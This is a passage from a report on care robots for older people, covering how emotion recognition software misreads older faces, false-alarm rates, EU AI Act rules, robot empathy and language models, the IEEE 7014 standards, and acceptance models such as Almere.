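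In the second part, Wang kept each network's features fixed and replaced only the last layer. Wang trained one new layer on photographs of 36 young people, another on photographs of 36 older people and a third on photographs of 18 of each, then tested all three on older people who were not in the training data. The age gap was 11 to 21 points with the layer trained on young faces and 4 points or less with the layer trained on older faces. The mixed layer achieved most of that improvement.

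The frozen features, then, already contained the information the software needed to tell a resting older face from a sad one, but the last layer weighted them wrongly. This is encouraging, because photographs of a few dozen people are enough to refit the last layer.

The original layers may have been so poor because older people are scarce in the training photographs or because studio portraits differ from internet pictures. Wang could not separate the two causes, but the results suggest that both matter. Even the new layer trained on young studio faces did much better on older people than the original, at 87.8 against 78.2 percent for the best model and 74.5 against 46.8 percent for the weakest. Part of that improvement comes from choosing among six labels instead of seven, but some of it must come from training on studio portraits.

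Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, changed the training instead. They used software to estimate the age of each person in 257,168 AffectNet photographs, then gave more weight to rare combinations of age and emotion. If there were 100 pictures of disgusted older people and 10,000 of happy younger adults, each picture in the first group would count 100 times as much as each in the second. In their best network, the gap between adults under 60 and older people fell from 9.2 to 3.8 points on the F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false ones. Accuracy for younger adults did not fall.

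The two studies reach different conclusions about wrinkles. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that their networks relied on much the same areas for sadness, anger and neutral faces, mainly the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips, and they suspect that folds in those areas mislead the software. Wang thinks the evidence contradicts this explanation, and the classifier without skin texture shows that older faces are harder to classify even when wrinkles play no part. But that classifier used the neutral face as its starting point, so it never had to recognise one. Wrinkles could still explain why the AffectNet models call a resting older face sad.

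Earlier tests found the same gap. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested four commercial systems, from Amazon, Face++, Microsoft and Sighthound, on the FACES photographs in 2019 and 2020. All four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older ones, and none averaged above 68 percent for the older group. These products are now old, but few researchers have followed up the finding. A 2025 systematic review that Wang cites found only 31 studies of deep learning and older people's expressions in almost ten years, only six of which examined whether age affected accuracy. Many image collections can't be used to study how age affects accuracy. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) found that only 26 percent of 92 face collections recorded anything about age.

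The agreement between these studies is limited as evidence because Wang, Kim and colleagues, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues all relied on the same 57 older people in FACES. Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) offer some independent support in *Female, white, 27?*. They tested two other algorithms and found that results were best for people under 34 and much worse for older people.

### Faces that nobody posed

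Studio photographs show people posing emotions such as sadness, whereas *MECO* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) recorded older people's unposed reactions. The 42 participants were aged 57 to 85 and lived independently in China, and 15 had mild cognitive impairment. They watched clips of two to four minutes designed to evoke particular emotions, then reported what they had felt. The software had to identify which of five emotions they had reported.

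The best version of the software averaged 25.9 percent accuracy on people who were not in its training data, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Adding signals from the heart and brain did not help. Accuracy reached about 66 percent on people who were in the training data, but this overstates how well the software recognised emotion. The team trained it on the first 60 percent of each recording and tested it on the last 20 percent, so it may partly have recognised how a particular person looked during a particular clip. A robot that learned its owner's face over months might do better than 26 percent, but this test does not show how much better.

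People's facial expressions during conversation can also mislead the software. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues had 20 people aged 22 to 90 talk twice with a humanoid robot, and asked them afterwards what they had felt. The software that analysed their faces was right 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. It labelled 25 of the 40 conversations as disgust or anger, although most people said they had felt happy, calm or attentive. The researchers think people look serious when they concentrate on talking to a machine. Software may also overestimate happiness. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), it detected happiness 98 percent of the time while one participant talked with a robot, but that person may have been enjoying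 the conversation or just being polite.

Participants in Dragut and colleagues' study did not seem to notice the errors. Their average agreement that the robot understood their emotions was 3.6 on a five-point scale after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether emotion recognition works.

### Voice and words

Software that infers emotion from a voice works much like the face version. It extracts features such as pitch, loudness and pace, or uses a neural network that learns its own features, and then assigns a label. Published accuracies often exceed 90 percent. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that many of these figures are misleading because researchers split their recordings at random. The same speaker then appears in both the training and test data, and the model can score higher because it was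 trained on that voice. Their audit tests seven model set-ups from five published papers, first with a random split and then with speakers who are absent from the training data, which resembles a robot's situation when it first arrives in a care home.

None of this work examines older speakers separately. Chen and colleagues recorded their participants' voices but have not yet analysed the sound. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which speech systems made more recognition errors on the voices of children and older people than on other adults' voices. Language matters too. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), which compares Danish teenagers with adults over 55, questions whether models trained mainly on English work well on Danish. A voice that trembles with age could plausibly be mistaken for a frightened one, much as a lined face can be mistaken for a sad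 one, but these studies do not show this.

Words are the most promising of the three. Dragut and colleagues also gave the transcript of each conversation to a language model from OpenAI, which named the emotion correctly 45 percent of the time while choosing from a longer list than the face software had. However, a program that always answered "happy" would have been right 35 percent of the time. The model recognised 12 of 14 happy conversations but missed almost all the calm and attentive ones. It also confused the emotions in a story with those of the person telling it. If someone described an old fright that now seemed funny, the model tended to report fear.

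That mistake matters for older people, who often talk about the past. A woman who recalls her brother's death in 1962 may be glad to talk about him. Reading emotion from words also requires accurate transcription and a speaker who can still find the words. Some residents of a dementia unit lose their speech first, so the software has to rely on the face and the voice, which are its weaker sources.

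### One true alarm in eight

Suppose a care home wants a robot to alert staff when a resident is distressed, and that residents are distressed in 100 of 1,000 moments and calm in the other 900. Assume that the robot detects 80 of the 100 moments of distress and wrongly flags 62 percent of the calm ones, the rate at which the AffectNet models classified older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. It would then raise 80 true alarms and 558 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be real.

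The general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (d × c) ÷ (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

Here *d* is the share of moments with real distress, *c* is the share of those moments that the system detects, and *f* is the share of calm moments that it wrongly flags as distress. The table shows the effect of changing *f* or *d*.

| Real distress per 1,000 moments | Calm moments wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
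|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 80 | 558 | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 10% | 80 | 90 | nearly half |
| 10 | 10% | 8 | 99 | 1 in 13 |

A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is realistic for younger people, since the two AffectNet models misclassified only 5 to 10 percent of young neutral faces. Even at that rate, more than half the alarms would be false. If distress is rarer, the share of true alarms falls further, even though the software performs no worse.

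The example is simplified. The 62 percent comes from posed photographs, and a real system might wait for several seconds of sadness before it alerts anyone. Waiting helps with passing errors, such as those caused by a shadow or a yawn, but not if the software misreads the resting shape of someone's face, because that error persists. One resident might then set off alarms all day while her neighbour sets off none. A baseline of each person's resting face, like the one Yang and colleagues recorded, addresses this problem, though their study did not test whether it reduces false alarms.

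False alarms send staff on unnecessary trips, and after enough of them staff may stop responding. A companion robot that responds to a misread emotion itself, without alerting staff, might tell a contented woman several times a day that she seems sad.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as images of the face. The definition therefore covers software that analyses expressions or tone of voice, but not software that works only from a transcript. The Hyodol doll falls outside it when passing a user's words to ChatGPT, but would fall within it if it also analysed the pitch of her voice for sadness. Words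 were the more accurate source in Dragut and colleagues' study, so the definition excludes the method that may work best, though general data protection law still covers that method.

The Act's preamble includes shame, embarrassment and satisfaction among its examples of emotions, none of which is among the usual seven labels. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A camera used only to detect pain in residents who cannot speak is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act, though other rules, such as those on medical devices, may apply.

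Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is both the residents' home and the carers' workplace. The preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education, which suggests that it protects carers more than residents. A manager who used a robot's camera to check whether carers looked cheerful would breach the ban. The preamble also cites the limited reliability of such systems and how poorly they generalise, which fits the evidence on older faces.

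Where the Act allows emotion recognition, whoever operates the system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, at the latest when they first encounter it. In a care home, that includes residents, staff and visitors, some of whom may resent being watched even if the software is accurate. A resident with dementia may forget the explanation within minutes, and the Act does not specify how often to repeat it.

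The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, so makers will have to use training and test data that suitably represent the people the system is meant for, state its accuracy, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a care home that wants accuracy figures for people over 70 will have to ask the maker for them.

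## Empathy: what a robot can have of it, and whether care needs more

Recognising what someone feels is only one part of empathy. A daughter who notices that her mother has gone quiet and seems sad may also feel sad herself and sit down to comfort her. Psychologists make similar distinctions. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) distinguishes perspective taking (understanding what another person thinks or feels), experience sharing (feeling some of it too) and empathic concern (which includes wanting to relieve the person's suffering).

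The three do not always occur together. A fraudster may know exactly how lonely a widow is and feel nothing for her. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shares the distress without understanding it. A paramedic may do everything a frightened patient needs while feeling only concentration.

Care robots can recognise feelings to a limited extent, using software that infers them from faces or words, though it often misreads older people. A robot can also respond by speaking a kind sentence or calling a nurse, but it does so because of its programming or training, and nothing in it clearly corresponds to a person's wish to help. Nobody has shown that any care robot shares a feeling. McStay and Bakir, who study emotional AI, call the machine's version "weak" empathy and worry that it can imitate the "strong" human kind without the care and accountability behind it.

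### What language models changed

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s, responded to people with its posture, tone of voice and face, but without words. According to *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), most early work on empathy in robots and animated characters also relied on nonverbal responses, because conversation was too hard for machines. But people who played a game against MAX, an animated character, found it odd that MAX cheered when they won.

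Programmers of older talking robots listed things people might say and stored a reply to each. "My sister died on Sunday" might match an entry for bad news and trigger "I'm sorry to hear that", or match nothing and trigger "I don't understand". A language model builds its reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is after everything before it, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. The reply can therefore mention the sister by name, and the holiday together that the person described ten minutes earlier.

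This mainly improves one step of the loop, choosing a response. The other steps can still spoil a fitting reply. *Interactive Communication* (2025) gives the example of an accurate language model that feels socially inappropriate because its voice, face, gaze or timing does not suit the moment.

The strongest evidence that a machine can word a reply empathically comes from readers' ratings. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. The models' replies tended to follow a template, which hardly matters to someone who reads one reply but may tire a person who hears several a day for a year.

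*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that raters judged AI replies more compassionate even than those of trained crisis responders. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) asked separately about the three kinds of empathy in two experiments with 641 and 500 people. Relationship advice from a language model scored higher for understanding the person and for wanting to help, but had no consistent advantage in sharing the person's feelings.

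Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a misfortune, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then pick a reply from one of two truthfully labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". In the three experiments, participants chose the human deck 57, 58 and 62 percent of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two experiments, where undergraduates had written the human replies. In the third, the human replies came from crisis responders and other writers selected for quality, and the gap shrank to about 0.2. Much of the AI's lead therefore came from comparing it with average writers. The participants' mean age was 37 in the first experiment and 19 in the other two, so the preference for a human source may be stronger, weaker or absent among people of 80.

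### Older people in conversation with these systems

In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) tested a humanoid robot called ARI at a geriatric day hospital in Paris. From May to July 2023, ten patients talked to a version that used mostly rules and stored answers. From September to December, eighteen other patients talked to a version with a language model. Their average age was 78.

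The robot gave a relevant, coherent answer in 9 of 36 exchanges before the change and in 70 of 94 after it. On an acceptability questionnaire scored from 6 to 30, the average rose from 12.8 to 20.8, still below the 25.81 that counts as high. With the language model, the robot also began to break off sentences halfway, which happened in 14 of the 94 exchanges.

Emotional engagement, which observers scored from smiles, laughter and other visible reactions, rose only from 2.92 to 3.33 out of 5, and the difference could be due to chance. The team had introduced ARI as a robot to help with directions, appointments and entertainment, so patients had little reason to confide in it. The two groups also consisted of different people, and the researchers had improved the robot's on-screen transcription and vision at the same time. The study is good evidence that a robot with a language model can answer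 older people better, but only weak evidence about whether it can console them.

Studies of company and comfort are smaller. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes interviews with 17 older people in London and 8 outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot with a language model. They valued the prospect of company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a trial in which 8 people with early dementia used MindTalker, a conversational program running on GPT-4, for about a month. They enjoyed the novelty but wanted more meaningful conversation, and stressed that nothing could replace human connection.

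Some older people like how language models reply to them. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025) tested small language models on supportive dialogue about post-traumatic stress, and participants over 60 rated one model's replies 3.66 for empathy, compared with 3.48 from younger adults. The older group seemed to favour replies that acknowledged the feeling and then suggested something simple to do. But *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which older adults found humanlike conversation about mental health inauthentic and uncanny. It may be easier to rate a written reply than to accept one from a machine about one's own troubles.

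Longer trials at home are only beginning. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes an early-stage trial of Robin, a language-model assistant on smart speakers in an assisted-living community.

In one of the better-designed trials so far of comforting talk through a robot, people rather than a language model wrote the replies. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo to four weeks with a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, or to no robot. When a participant spoke to the robot, at any hour, a trained operator wrote a sympathetic reply and the robot read it aloud. Among the 68 who finished, whose average age was 82, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more with the robot than without it, on a scale from 20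 to 80. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points. The result shows that people can help a lonely person through a robot, but the trial did not test whether software could write the replies equally well.

### Does good care need feeling?

Many people who have heard all this would still object to leaving care to such a machine. Their argument has a simple form:

1. Good care requires the carer to feel with the person.
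2. Robots do not feel.
3. So robots cannot give good care.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises.

Nursing theory and the ethics of care support the first. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* concerns what happens to care when one participant "cannot be affected in return". A carer who sees a man in pain is affected by it and may still be thinking about him after her shift. Her concern gives him some reason to trust her when no manager is watching. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* draws on the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson, who held that caring includes responding to a suffering person and answering for what one does. A robot carries out functions but cannot answer for them, so the responsibility stays with the people and institutions that use it.

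A nurse can act warmly without feeling warm. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this surface acting, and found it throughout service work. A frightened man is calmer when she holds his hand, and he may never know that she is thinking about something else. If that is good care, premise 1 is false as it stands.

Premise 1 also treats caring for someone and caring about them as the same thing. A son living abroad may care deeply about his father but do nothing for him for months, while a paid carer who barely knows the father washes him gently every morning. Robots could do some of the work of caring for someone. The two kinds of care are connected, though, because people who care about someone tend to notice things nobody asked them to check, such as a wedding ring that has become loose.

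A third objection concerns how human carers behave. In *Dementia Reconsidered* (1997), Tom Kitwood, a social psychologist at the University of Bradford, used the term "malignant social psychology" for everyday treatment that wears away the sense of being a person. Staff talk over a resident's head as if she were absent, speak faster than she can follow, tell her she isn't really upset, or laugh at her mistakes. Kitwood did not think most of them meant harm. They were often kind people who had picked up the habits of the place.

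Kitwood's observations are weaker evidence against premise 1 than they first seem to be. They show that people who can feel may still give poor care, but the premise says only that good care requires feeling. One could even say that the staff failed because they had stopped feeling with the residents. His account does undermine comparisons between a robot and an ideal nurse. The fair comparison is with the care a resident would otherwise get, which on a bad ward may be very little.

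Robots can also fail in the ways Kitwood described. ARI often ignored people, and some of the Paris patients blamed themselves. One asked, "Am I speaking loud enough?" A woman with dementia who gets no answer may also blame herself, with nobody there to tell her that the microphone is at fault.

### Being valued by someone who counts

Recognition gives defenders of premise 1 a better argument than feeling does. The German philosopher Axel Honneth argued in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992) that people learn to trust, respect and value themselves because others love them, respect their rights and esteem what they contribute. Honneth took from Hegel the idea that recognition must be mutual, so someone's regard matters to me only if I see that person as able to judge. A retired carpenter values praise from a fellow carpenter but not the same words from a vending machine. Kitwood's view fits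 this, since he treated personhood as a standing that people give one another in relationships. On this account, a robot cannot give a person that standing.

The reply also explains how the distracted nurse differs from the robot. She feels little tonight, but the man still matters to her. She would be ashamed to leave him in wet sheets, she could have walked past his door, and he can complain to her in the morning. So the premise should change from "the carer must feel with the person" to "the person must matter to someone who gives the care", which includes the nurse but still excludes the robot.

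Some researchers reject the reply. Wenger and colleagues describe the view that the important thing is whether the person feels cared for, comforted and understood, whatever the source. On this view machines have advantages, because they do not tire or avoid people who are distressing to be with. The disagreement is about whether what matters is feeling valued or being valued. Questionnaires can measure only the first, which this report calls perceived recognition, and a person might score high on it even if nobody valued them. Most people would not want that for themselves, which is a reason to think that being valued matters. But someone in late dementia who relaxes at a kind voice, with no idea whose it is, gains something that Honneth's theory does not explain well.

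Even the amended premise does not show that robots have no place in good care, because care rarely comes from one carer. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* reports a view that robots should be used alongside human carers, as a resource with strengths of their own, and not seen as poor copies of people. Suppose a daughter buys her mother a talking doll and still rings every evening, while a council gives the same doll to the woman next door and cancels her weekly visitor. The dolls behave identically, but the first woman matters to someone involved in her care, while the second has good reason to feel that she matters less than before. The BOCCO emo trial falls between these cases, since real people wrote the replies, but they worked in shifts and the participants heard them all in one robot's voice.

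### Whether robots feel nothing

Premise 2 is probably true of the robots now in care homes, but it is harder to prove than most people assume. The argument for it is that these robots have no needs and nothing at stake. A language model learns from human writing, so it will produce "I'm so sorry" in the right place whether or not it feels anything. For the same reason, a robot's statement that it feels sad is almost no evidence that it does.

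Some philosophers hold that feelings depend on how a system is organised rather than on what it is made of, so a machine could in principle have them. Others think that feeling requires a living body. There is no agreed test for whether a machine has feelings, and the answer could differ between PARO, with its touch sensors, and a large language model. Even a machine that had some kind of experience would not necessarily feel the sorrow it was expressing. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody has good reason to believe the robot feels what it shows, which is hard to dispute at present.

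### The same question forty times

A woman with dementia asks when her daughter is coming, and by evening she has asked forty times. Her husband answers gently until about the fifteenth time, while the robot's answers stay equally friendly throughout the day.

*Robots Like Me* quotes a 1980s passage in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck imagine a robot for old people whose best quality is that it listens. The robot says "Tell me again", and they add that "it means it". The writer who quotes the passage was appalled by it.

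Patience usually means putting up with something without giving in to irritation. The robot has no irritation to resist, so on this definition it is only tireless. We also call people patient when they are so even-tempered that repetition never bothers them, but they still give up time they could have spent elsewhere, while the robot gives up nothing. A husband who answers his wife's question fifteen times gives up time for her. If she could see this, she would have reason to be grateful to him in a way she could not be to the robot.

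A friendly answer may be worth more than a sigh to a woman who has asked the same question forty times. She does not remember the earlier answers, so a sharp reply would seem unkind and unprovoked to her. The robot's tirelessness therefore benefits her, even if it is not a virtue.

A robot's ability to answer the same question endlessly also has a drawback. "On Thursday" is correct every time, but someone who asks forty times may be frightened, in pain or in need of the toilet. A good carer starts to wonder about this after a few repetitions, partly because the repetition wears on her. A robot does not tire, so designers would have to build in another prompt, for instance by having the software count the repetitions, try a response other than the date, and tell a person. They would also have to keep the answer consistent, since a language model composes each reply afresh and might say Wednesday.

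### What IEEE 7014 asks of designers

The engineering association IEEE has an ethical standard for emulated empathy, IEEE 7014-2024, which gives guidance on developing, deploying and decommissioning machines that imitate empathy. Decommissioning matters for companion robots because an older person may lose a robot they talk to every day if the company switches off its servers.

According to its working group, IEEE 7014 covers systems that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. This is broader than the EU's definition of emotion recognition, so the standard should apply to Hyodol's greeting as well as to a camera used to detect sadness. The standard's stated purpose is to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

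Ben Bland, the group's chair, set out the main concerns in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* while the group was still drafting. Designers should treat data about feelings as more intimate than a name or address, obtain meaningful consent, and allow for differences in how cultures express emotion. They should also be able to explain to anyone affected how the system selects emotional data, interprets them and acts on the result. In a care home, that would mean being able to tell a resident or her daughter why a robot tried to cheer the resident up.

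The group did not want to prescribe one correct ethics for every situation, but it also feared that vague guidance would let companies pass off ordinary products as ethical. As Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021) explains, it chose a mix of firm guidance and tools that developers use to assess themselves. Self-assessment is weak because companies judge their own products leniently. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or a buyer's contract requires it, though a care home or local council could easily add that requirement.

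An extension, IEEE 7014.1, which IEEE (2026) approved in February, covers general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or partner. It would probably apply to a doll that converses through ChatGPT, but not to PARO. Andrew McStay is its chair, and his laboratory, the Emotional AI Lab, summarises the 29 recommendations in *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. Developers should be open that the product is a machine, should not use emotion to keep people talking longer, and should not overstate what the system understands. They should also never blur the difference between performing care and feeling it. This is a firmer position on premise 2 than philosophy can justify, but it is sensible for an industry that profits when customers believe its products feel care. A company that followed the standard could still build a robot that asks an old man to tell his story again, but could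 not promise, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck did, that the robot means it.

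## Acceptance: what it means and how it is measured

A robot may go unused even if its makers follow every recommendation in IEEE 7014, because doing so does not ensure that older people will accept it. One study can find high acceptance and another low acceptance without either being wrong.

### Five meanings of acceptance

Researchers use the word for at least five things:

- Attitude is whether someone likes the idea of the robot.
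- Intention to use is what people predict about their own future use, usually on a questionnaire.
- First use is trying the robot, often because a researcher or a daughter has brought it along.
- Continued use means still using it after months, when the novelty has gone and something has probably broken at least once.
- Ethical acceptability is a judgement about whether it is right to use such a robot at all.

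Acceptance can mean using a care robot or approving of it, and a person may do one without the other. A widow may talk to a robot doll every day because the council gave it to her and the evenings are long, yet think the council should have sent a person. Her neighbour may approve of the doll for other people without wanting one. The maker's count of Hyodol dolls in use is also weak evidence of how many older people still talk to one.

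In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind among 298 health workers, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each watched short videos of four robots and answered on seven-point scales. They judged the ethics of the robot's behaviour by placing it between pairs of words such as "unfair" and "fair", and rated statements about their intention to use the robot within the next 12 or 24 months.

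| Robot | Ethical judgement, US | Ethical judgement, Mexico and Chile | Intention, US | Intention, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 6.11 | 6.21 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| Helps patients into bed | 5.82 | 6.15 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.85 | 6.07 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Supports walking | 6.16 | 6.45 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

The workers in Mexico and Chile gave the walking robot, a wearable exoskeleton, the highest ethical score in the table and the lowest score for intention to use it. Their written answers often mentioned price and unequal access. If a hospital cannot afford an exoskeleton, its staff have good reason not to expect to use one next year, even if they approve of it. A researcher who looked only at intention might wrongly conclude that the workers disapproved of the robot.

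Scores differed little between robots. The type of robot accounted for at most 1.6 percent of the variation in any of the five scores the team tested.

### From office software to robots

Most acceptance questionnaires are based on the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in the 1980s to explain why people use computer systems at work. Its two main factors are perceived usefulness, the belief that the system will help with a task, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it will take little effort. These beliefs shape people's attitude toward the system, which shapes their intention to use it and, in turn, their actual use.

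In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined eight theories, including Davis's, into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. It keeps versions of usefulness and ease of use under new names and adds two factors. Social influence is whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the equipment, knowledge and help she needs. How much each factor counts depends on the user's age, gender and experience, and on whether use is voluntary. One statement in the UTAUT questionnaire is that using the system will improve one's chances of a pay rise, which makes little sense for a retired person using a care robot.

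Heerink, Kröse and colleagues noted that the older models came from work on productivity systems and mostly left out enjoyment, although it seems crucial for things people use for pleasure. Heerink (2010), in *Assessing acceptance of assistive social robots by aging adults*, therefore rebuilt the questionnaire for older people. The resulting Almere model is named after the Dutch city where some participants lived. Its questionnaire has 39 statements, which people usually rate on a five-point scale from total disagreement to total agreement. The table shows the factors the model adds to usefulness and ease of use.

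| Factor | Meaning | Sample statement | What it influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Pleasure in using the robot | "I find the robot enjoyable" | Intention, ease of use |
| Sociability | The robot seems able to behave sociably | "I feel the robot understands me" | Enjoyment, social presence |
| Social presence | The sense of being with a social being | "Sometimes the robot seems to have real feelings" | Enjoyment |
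| Trust | Belief in the robot's integrity and reliability | "I would follow the advice the robot gives me" | Sociability |
| Adaptivity | The robot seems able to adjust to changing needs | "I think the robot can be adaptive to what I need" | Usefulness, attitude |
| Anxiety | Anxious or emotional reactions to using it | "I find the robot scary" | Usefulness, ease of use, attitude |

The UTAUT questionnaire already measured anxiety, including the fear of losing information by pressing the wrong key. Heerink kept this factor but changed the fears it covered.

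### The model as a sum

In the Almere model, five factors lead directly to intention. A researcher averages each person's answers to the statements for a factor and assumes that intention is a weighted sum of these averages:

intention = a + b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × ease of use + b₃ × attitude + b₄ × enjoyment + b₅ × social influence + e

Here *a* is a constant, each *b* is a weight, and *e* is the part of the person's intention that the factors do not predict. A similar sum predicts use from intention, social influence and facilitating conditions.

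The weights come from the data, through a calculation known as linear regression. It finds the weights that make the gaps between predicted and stated intention, squared and added up, as small as possible. The share of variation that the model explains, called R², compares those gaps with the original spread of answers:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps ÷ sum of squared differences from the average intention)

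An R² of 0 means that the factors predict no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means perfect prediction. Structural equation modelling, a more demanding method, estimates the links between all the factors at once. Heerink advises using at least 15 to 20 participants per factor for this method, but admits that researchers in this field often cannot find that many.

*The effects of gender and personality of robot assistants on customers' acceptance* estimates how strongly four factors predict intention to use a robot, though its participants were people a robot had just helped with a front-desk kind of task, not older people in care. The weights were 0.41 for usefulness, 0.33 for social influence, 0.20 for enjoyment and −0.19 for ease of use. Each weight is the predicted change in intention, in standard deviations (a measure of how far people typically are from the average),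 when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Suppose a woman is one standard deviation above average on usefulness and enjoyment, average on ease of use, and one below average on social influence because her son thinks the robot is silly. Her predicted intention is 0.41 + 0.20 − 0.33 = 0.28 standard deviations above average.

Ease of use has a negative weight when comparing people who find the robot equally useful and enjoyable. This looks odd, but such reversals can appear when factors overlap. Together, the factors explained 49 percent of the variation in intention to use the robot.

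Heerink's results were stronger. The factors in a questionnaire based on UTAUT explained 37 percent of the variation in intention to use iCat, a tabletop robot with a cat's face, and 59 percent for a character on a screen. The Almere model explained 63 to 79 percent of the variation in intention in four experiments with 30 to 88 people. *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (2010), a journal paper on the model, gives 59 to 79 percent for intention and 49 to 59 percent for actual use.

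These percentages somewhat overstate how well the model explains people's intention to use the robot. With five factors and 30 people, even random answers would give an R² of about 17 percent on average. The participants also rated the factors and their intention on the same questionnaire, and someone who has just agreed that using the robot is good will tend to agree that she plans to use it. Heerink expects only some of the links to hold for any particular system, which makes the model hard to refute.

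The evidence on use is even more limited. In one experiment, an iCat stood in care institutions for a week. In the other, 30 people living independently had Steffie, a talking guide on their computer screens, for ten days. Only the iCat is a robot, and neither experiment can show what people do after months. The statements about intention also refer to "the next few days", so a match with behaviour over a week or so is not very surprising.

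Intention may predict use less well elsewhere. *Understanding older adults' adoption of smart product-service systems for medication management*, a study from China, reports a weight of 0.486 for intention on use. Intention was the only factor leading to use in that model, so it accounts for about 24 percent of the variation in use (0.486 squared).

### Where emotion enters, and what is missing

Apart from enjoyment, the feelings in the Almere model affect intention to use a robot only indirectly. If a robot seems sociable, people enjoy it more, and enjoyment makes them more inclined to use it. An indirect effect is the product of the weights along its path. In the front-desk study, sociability had a weight of 0.32 on enjoyment, and enjoyment had a weight of 0.20 on intention, so sociability's indirect effect on intention was only 0.06. Adaptivity affected intention through both usefulness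 and enjoyment, and its total effect was about 0.35.

On these numbers, a robot that adjusts to what people need gains far more acceptance than one that is charming. But the numbers come from a service desk, where people are not looking for company. Ruf, Lehmann and Misoch (2020), in *Service Robots*, cite a laboratory study by de Graaf and Ben Allouch in which enjoyment explained actual use of a robot and usefulness did not. How much each matters may well depend on what the robot is for.

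Anxiety is the only unpleasant feeling that has its own factor. Ruf and colleagues criticize acceptance research for treating emotions marginally and in very general terms. When they gave older adults a list of 30 negative words, the participants most often chose "tense", "unwell" and "dissatisfied", and only "tense" is close to anxiety.

The Almere model also has no factor for emotion recognition. The closest item is the statement about feeling understood, which researchers average with three others, including one about whether the robot is nice. This item measures the respondent's impression, which can be wrong, as it often was in Dragut and colleagues' experiment.

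The model also has no factor for dignity. A retired headmaster might find a talking doll useful for remembering his pills, easy to use and quite funny, but feel that it talks to him as if he were three. His attitude score may drop, but the researcher cannot tell why. The model treats agreement with the statement "I think the staff would like me using the robot" as a reason for use. However, a resident who depends on those staff may be reporting pressure to use it.

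Researchers can add such factors to acceptance models. *Acceptance of Technologies for Aging in Place*, which concerns home-assistance technology for older adults, includes loss of human touch. Loss of human touch had a weight of −0.25 on attitude, and attitude had a weight of 0.53 on intention to use the technology, so the indirect effect on intention was about −0.13. The expectation of living safely and independently had a positive effect roughly twice as large, at about 0.27. *Why Would I Use This in My Home?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2019) also argues for models that combine a wider range of factors.

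### What people would let a robot do

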